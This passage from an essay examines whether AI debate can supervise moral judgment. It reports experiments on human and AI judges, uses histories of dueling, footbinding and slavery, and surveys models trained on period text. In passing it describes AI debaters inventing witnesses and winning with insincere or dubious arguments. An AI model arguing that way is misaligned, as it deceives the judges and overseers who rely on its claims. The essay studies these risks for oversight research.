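The reversal is unsurprising, because the researchers told the judge to apply different standards. They also tested it on only one question, which isn't a moral one. But real judges bring their own standards without being told to. If two judges would reward different answers to the same moral question, a developer who chooses between them is partly choosing what the model will learn to say.

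### Can debate correct a judge who starts out wrong?

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used questions with known answers from ten subjects in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the subject. For instance, a judge might believe that supersonic airliners never existed, and then read a debate about an accident involving one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each.

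The human judges' improvement, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, is less impressive than it looks because they started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages correspond to a group of 92 people, and a group of that size could reach 57.6 percent by luck. When Carro and colleagues included other participants, who read the debates before joining a group discussion, accuracy after a debate was 61.3 percent, which is much less likely to be due to luck.

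Consultancy, in which people questioned a single model that argued for one answer, did not help them. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. This suggests that hearing from an opponent matters, although the difference between debate and consultancy could partly reflect their different starting points.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one person. A majority vote was right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterward. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the figure after the debate to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

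AI judges responded less consistently. The table compares the human judges with AI models that had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
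| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically clear. Most of these models could answer most of the questions correctly without debate, so debate could help them less than it could help people.

Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under these instructions from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. Claude may simply have been following its instructions, in which case we can learn little from the result about how it would treat a mistake of its own.

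Discussion among AI judges could make their judgments worse. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5 percent of the time but wrong answers only 8.6 percent of the time. Panels of different models did much better, with minority judges giving up correct answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent. Developers who use several AI judges therefore have good reason to choose different models.

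It is unclear how much of this applies to moral questions. A debater can correct a false belief about supersonic airliners by mentioning that people bought tickets on them, but there may be no such fact to offer someone who thinks loyalty matters more than honesty. Human judges who were less sure of their answer before the debate seemed to gain slightly more from it, although that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, debate may help least with people's strongest moral convictions.

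### What researchers can measure without an answer key

Researchers can test how stable the verdicts are without knowing the right answers, by changing the speaking order, the wording, the debaters or the judge. When Carro and colleagues reworded the 300 questions in the 2025 study, at least one of the four models changed its answer on 155 of them. If a dilemma has one right answer and the rewording hasn't altered it, a model that answers the two versions differently must be wrong at least once.

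The same reasoning sets a minimum for the judge's errors. When both debaters wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its more common answer to a question 84.5 percent of the time on average. If every question has exactly one right answer, at least 15.5 percent of its verdicts were wrong, and as many as 84.5 percent were wrong if its more common answer was always the wrong one. Consistency can't narrow this range further, and even a judge that gave the same answer each time it saw a question could be right about every question or none.

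Researchers can also ask judges for their opinion before and after a debate, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026. This would show whether a moral debate changed any judge's mind, but not whether the change was an improvement, because bad arguments can also persuade judges.

Using public opinion as the answer key would not solve this, because it would measure how well debate leads judges to the popular answer, and the popular answer about dueling or slavery was once wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen deliberately chose posts on which commenters disagreed, so a majority vote would have been an especially poor guide there.

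## What the histories imply for supervising moral judgment by debate

If most people were once wrong about slavery, it seems risky to train an AI system on the verdicts of ordinary judges. Appiah published *The Honor Code* eight years before Irving and colleagues proposed debate, so the following objection is an inference from his histories, not an argument he made:

1. Training by debate rewards a model for arguments that win over a judge.
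2. Moral arguments did not end dueling, footbinding or slavery.
3. Sound moral arguments therefore often fail to win people over.
4. Training by debate will therefore often reward wrong moral answers.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. Ending a practice may take courage, money or votes in Parliament, but a judge needs none of these to give a verdict.

Appiah's own account makes the third step harder to defend. He thinks people knew these practices were wrong long before they gave them up. If so, a judge in 1720 asked only whether dueling was wrong could have answered correctly. Davis's account supports the third step better, since he writes in The New York Review of Books that people accepted slavery for thousands of years with hardly any protest. But he rejects the second step, because he thinks changing moral arguments did a great deal to end slavery. The objection therefore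 combines Appiah's claim that arguments did little with Davis's claim that most people weren't convinced slavery was wrong, and neither man accepts both.

A narrower objection remains. Before a moral revolution, most of the available judges may be wrong, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn their mistake. If Davis is right about slavery, most judges can stay wrong for a very long time.

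The way debate assigns rewards makes the problem worse. If 10 percent of judges rule that slavery is wrong, a copy of the model that argues this loses 0.8 points per debate on average. If 40 percent do, it still loses 0.2. Opinion could move a long way without training changing the model's answer, which would change only once more than half of the judges ruled that slavery is wrong. A simple poll of the judges would have the same flaw. Debate improves on a poll only if hearing the arguments raises the share of judges who choose the right answer, for instance from 40 percent to 55.

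### A thought experiment with judges of the time

Suppose two copies of a capable model debated each practice before a typical judge of the time, once early in its history and once late. The debaters may cite any fact that people could have discovered then. The judge decides whether the practice is wrong and what a particular person should do about it. The verdicts in this table are guesses based on the histories.

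| Judge | Is the practice wrong? | What should this person do? |
|---|---|---|
| English gentleman, 1720 | Probably yes, since church and law condemn dueling | Accept the challenge |
| English gentleman, 1844 | Yes | Probably refuse it |
| Mother in a Chinese village where most families bind, 1835 | Unclear, though she knows how much binding hurts | Bind her daughter's feet |
| Chinese official in a coastal city, 1905 | Yes, partly because footbinding disgraces China | Leave his daughter's feet alone |
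| London shopkeeper, 1700 | Probably no, since he has never heard a serious case against slavery | Go on selling sugar |
| London shopkeeper, 1792 | Yes for the slave trade, less clearly for slavery | Sign the petition |

People who ask an AI model for moral advice often want to know what they should do themselves. Dueling looks like an easy case for debate if the judge has to rule only on the practice, but a gentleman in 1720 would have asked whether to accept a challenge. A model trained on other gentlemen's verdicts would have told him to fight. Appiah's claim that people already knew dueling was wrong doesn't help with the gentleman's question, because they also thought a gentleman had to fight.

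The village mother's case is harder to call a mistake, because binding may be the best choice for a family acting alone. A good debater could propose something else, such as joining other families in a pledge. Irving and colleagues' design allows this because each debater states its own answer, but designs that give the debaters two fixed answers rule it out.

The shopkeeper of 1700 is the most dangerous judge in the table, but how dangerous he is depends on why he accepts slavery. If he has never heard the case against it, debaters could describe conditions on the slave ships and argue, as William Fox did in 1791, that people who buy sugar share the blame. Most of the relevant facts were available in 1700, but nobody had collected them for the public. In that case, debate might have produced the right verdict decades before the petitions did. If he has heard the case and rejected it because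 he thinks the Bible permits slavery, another debate may only give him better arguments for his view.

### What London audiences decided in 1788

Records of real debates can replace some of this guesswork. British History Online's *London debates* (1994) reprints newspaper notices from public debating societies, where Londoners paid to hear speakers and then voted on the question.

In February 1788, the School of Eloquence debated for two evenings whether "Justice, Christianity, Policy or Humanity" could justify the slave trade. On the first evening, an African man spoke against it from his own experience. On the second, a woman gave what was, according to the notice, the first speech by a woman at any debating society, and the audience voted against the trade.

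Coachmakers Hall held a five-evening debate on whether abolishing the slave trade would suit Britain's "political and commercial interests." Most speakers on the second evening seemed to favor abolition, but on March 6 the majority decided that total abolition would conflict with those interests. In September, an audience in the same hall decided that nobody who defended the slave trade could be a real friend to the country's constitutional liberties.

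These verdicts are compatible, since someone can think that the trade is unjust and that ending it would cost the country money. But a developer training a model who asked about justice would have rewarded arguments for abolition, while one who asked about the national interest would have rewarded arguments against it.

The votes are weak evidence of what Londoners in general thought, because people chose which debates to attend, each hall may have drawn a different crowd, and many of the notices were advertisements. The audiences were also unreliable in other ways. In January, one voted by a small majority that Samuel Johnson's belief in ghosts was justified. Still, some meetings were large. According to *‘An Absurd Rage for Public Speaking’* (2024), a woman argued for abolition before hundreds of people the night before Parliament first debated the slave trade in May 1789.

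Coachmakers Hall also debated whether any provocation could justify a duel. Unfortunately, the notice gives no verdict.

### How the wrong argument can win

Judges may decide a moral question by their own code before anyone speaks. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge kept to its usual answer in about 85 percent of debates, but only 77.7 percent of the time when it heard from a single model. Opposing arguments may partly cancel out, so that the judge falls back on its existing view. If so, debate makes it harder to talk a judge out of a view, whether that view is correct or mistaken. A gentleman of 1720 who heard good speeches for and against accepting a challenge to a duel might have ruled as he would have without them.

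Arguments from status or national strength can win for bad reasons. Kang Youwei's claim that footbinding produced weak children was dubious, but his conclusion was right. A reward based only on the verdict would have reinforced the dubious claim along with the conclusion. A model trained on that reward could then use the same kind of reason to defend a wrong conclusion elsewhere. In China the appeal to national strength supported the case against footbinding, but at Coachmakers Hall the appeal to national interest supported the slave trade.

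An opponent could have attacked Kang's claim by asking why centuries of footbinding had not weakened China sooner. But China had just lost a war to Japan, and a judge might have taken the defeat as proof that Kang was right.

Some moral questions also depend on evidence that doesn't exist until people live differently. At Coachmakers Hall, opponents of abolition warned that it might ruin British commerce "without any real benefit" to the people it was supposed to help. No British sugar colony had tried switching to free labor, so nobody could point to one in reply. Debate needs evidence that can't be faked, and neither side had any on this question.

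Debaters can still cite other people's experiments in living. The Manchus left their daughters' feet unbound, and by 1788 Quakers had been trying for about thirty years to end slaveholding among themselves. An AI debater could probably find more such cases than a human speaker. If nobody has tried anything similar, it can honestly recommend no more than a trial. Developers would then have to wait for the outcome before they knew which debater to reward.

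### Possible remedies

The histories suggest several ways to make debate safer on moral questions. Carro and colleagues' experiments on moral debate did not test these proposals.

Developers could use more varied judges, but simply adding judges helps only if most of them tend to be right. With 101 independent judges, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time if each has a 60 percent chance of ruling correctly, but only about 2 percent of the time if each has a 40 percent chance. Since most gentlemen tended to judge challenges to duels wrongly, consulting a hundred more of them would have made a wrong verdict more likely.

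Judges from different honor worlds are more useful. A panel of Chinese and foreign judges in 1835 would have split over footbinding, and the developer could have treated the split as a warning instead of training on the majority's verdict. But whoever chooses the panel could decide the outcome by that choice. A varied panel would also give no warning when nearly all societies make the same mistake, as Davis says they did about slavery.

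Testimony from the people affected could supply facts that the judge would otherwise miss. London's debating societies used such testimony. In 1788 the Westminster Forum advertised a speaker who had spent many years as a slave in the West Indies and would describe his capture. At Coachmakers Hall in January 1792, according to British History Online's *London debates*, a speaker showed the audience an iron mask that had appeared in court during Somerset's case. The audience was debating whether moral obligation and regard for "national character" required people to give up West Indian produce, so the organizers had combined morality and honor in a single question.

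An AI debater could invent a witness, so a judge would need some way to check that the testimony was real. Witnesses also disagree. Jacobus Capitein, who had been enslaved, defended slavery, and many women whose own feet had been bound went on to bind their daughters' feet. Some of those affected, such as animals and people not yet born, can't testify.

Another remedy is to score the debaters' reasons as well as the verdict. Suppose a debater gets 1 point for winning and loses half a point for each claim the opponent shows to be false. A debater who wins the case against footbinding with Kang's claim about weak children would get 0.5 if the opponent refutes it, while one who wins by describing the girls' pain would get 1. Over many debates, the model should learn to prefer the honest argument.

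This works only if the judge can recognize the false claim, and few officials in 1898 could have tested Kang's biology. It also doesn't stop judges from giving true claims too much weight. Refusing a duel really could ruin a gentleman's reputation, but that didn't make killing someone right. A debater could challenge the weight by applying the same reason to another case, such as by asking whether a man may rob a bank to save his reputation. Judges also shouldn't reward arguments simply for being clear and detailed, since insincere arguments can be both.

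Finally, researchers could test debate on causes that once won but were wrong, by checking whether it moves a judge with the beliefs of that time toward the right answer. The missing ground truth would come from our present view, assuming it is correct, which is reasonable for slavery but less so for disputed questions. A model could also learn the right answers to famous cases without getting better at noticing new mistakes.

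In practice, it is hard to find a judge who doesn't know how the dispute over slavery ended. Everyone alive today grew up after abolition, and an ordinary language model has been trained on a great deal of writing that condemns slavery.

### ProgressGym's models of nine centuries

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made an early attempt to model past moral views. They worried that AI systems trained on people's current preferences would reinforce current mistakes, and they wanted training methods that could learn from how human values change.

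They collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022. They further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on each century's texts, producing 18 models for nine centuries. They then asked the models 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, and summarized each model's values as 19 numbers.

These models represented people of the past, and an AI system learned from them one century at a time. In one test the system had to keep up with their changing values, and in another it had to predict the values of later centuries. In a third, the models also learned from the system, so a system that kept old values could slow the change in theirs.

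Qiu and colleagues compared training the system on the latest century's preferences with extending past trends, much as someone who saw approval of an idea rise from 20 to 30 percent might forecast 40 percent next. Neither approach was consistently better. On the test of anticipating later values, the best trend-based method scored 29.5 against 23.3 for the latest-century approach with one common training technique, but 31.3 against 31.7 with another. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory."

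Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. This is unsurprising, because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any of the old documents. They also used another modern model to clean up the documents and instructed it to translate old English into modern English.

A deeper problem is that the test of anticipating values counts movement toward later centuries' values as progress. A moral revolution can make things worse, so a system that correctly predicted such a change could score well by adopting worse values. Qiu and colleagues briefly suggest that AI systems could instead help with moral philosophy, which they think might produce new moral concepts rather than extend existing trends. Debate could be one way for AI systems to help, but ProgressGym doesn't test it.

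### Models that have read only old text

Asking a modern model to play a Victorian is not enough to simulate one reliably. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that giving a modern model examples of old prose did not make its writing fit the period. Further training on such prose produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The paper tentatively concludes that a reliable simulation may need a model trained on period texts from the start.

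Several groups have since built such models. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* describes TimeCapsuleLLM, a student's hobby project trained on London texts published between 1800 and 1875. Those years include emancipation and the last English duels, but the model's output isn't always coherent. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from before 1913. They also built a test of 2,344 events, partly to check whether the model contained information about anything after its cutoff.

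A larger model, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that some later information got in, so the model can give a little information about the Second World War. They also used Anthropic's Claude to grade Talkie's answers while training it to follow instructions, which gave it some modern habits. They hope that models trained on old text can eventually do this grading, which would make those models judges of how well a model follows instructions, though not yet of moral debates.

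The historian Benjamin Breen comes closer to the idea of a period judge. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he suggests simulating French peasants, artisans and priests from eighteenth-century records and having them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. He also suggests rerunning famous trials with different jurors from the same county and decade. He warns that the results would be structured speculation and would not show what really happened.

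Breen's tests show why Talkie would make a poor judge for most of the cases in the thought experiment. When he asked 100 copies what year it was, the median answer was around 1860, well after British emancipation and the last English duel. When he asked 70 copies about themselves, they overwhelmingly described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician or gentleman.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) has already used Talkie's moral verdicts in an experiment on living people. The 240 participants predicted how either Talkie or GPT-5.5 would complete sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a job when her husband can support the household. Before and after, they rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, ratings fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted Talkie's answers,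 and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who predicted GPT-5.5's.

Talkie's answers therefore made the past look worse than participants had expected. But Yakura and colleagues say that such a model can't establish what people of the time believed. Talkie also gave different answers when they repeated a question, so they chose one answer to each question in advance, favoring the position Talkie took most often. For the same reason, a period judge would have to judge each debate many times.

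*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, newspapers and trial records. One question asks how an Indian nationalist historian would have judged Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India, and a British colonial report serves as a wrong answer. A judge "from the 1920s" could have held either view, so researchers would need to specify whose beliefs they wanted to simulate.

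On the original writing tasks, authentic period answers averaged 90 points. The best model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7, and Talkie scored 32.9. The strongest modern models also tended toward caricature, for example by making female characters too pious. Researchers therefore have to choose between models that know too much about later history and models that are much less convincing as people of their time.

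### How a test with a period judge could work

Suppose researchers had a good model of a London audience in 1788 to act as the judge. They could ask it many times whether the slave trade was wrong, let two modern models debate the question using only facts available in that year, and then ask it again. They would repeat this with sound and unsound arguments on each side. Debate would pass the test if the sound arguments shifted the judge's answers more than the unsound ones did. The test would be most informative on questions the judge initially got wrong.

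Researchers could use the votes of 1788 to check the judge before relying on it. If it models those audiences faithfully, its answers should condemn the slave trade on grounds of justice but be less certain when the question is about commerce. Researchers could also check the judge against historical texts. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) uses changes in word use to estimate how moral feeling about slavery shifted over the centuries.

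Nobody has yet built a model that fits this description, and the judge of 1700 would be even harder to build. Breen found that Talkie could not convincingly imitate English from much before the eighteenth century, probably because it had seen too little of it. More old text would help only partly, because published writing mostly records the experience of elites, as Underwood and colleagues point out. The village mother of 1835 probably couldn't read or write, so she would have left almost nothing for a model to learn from.
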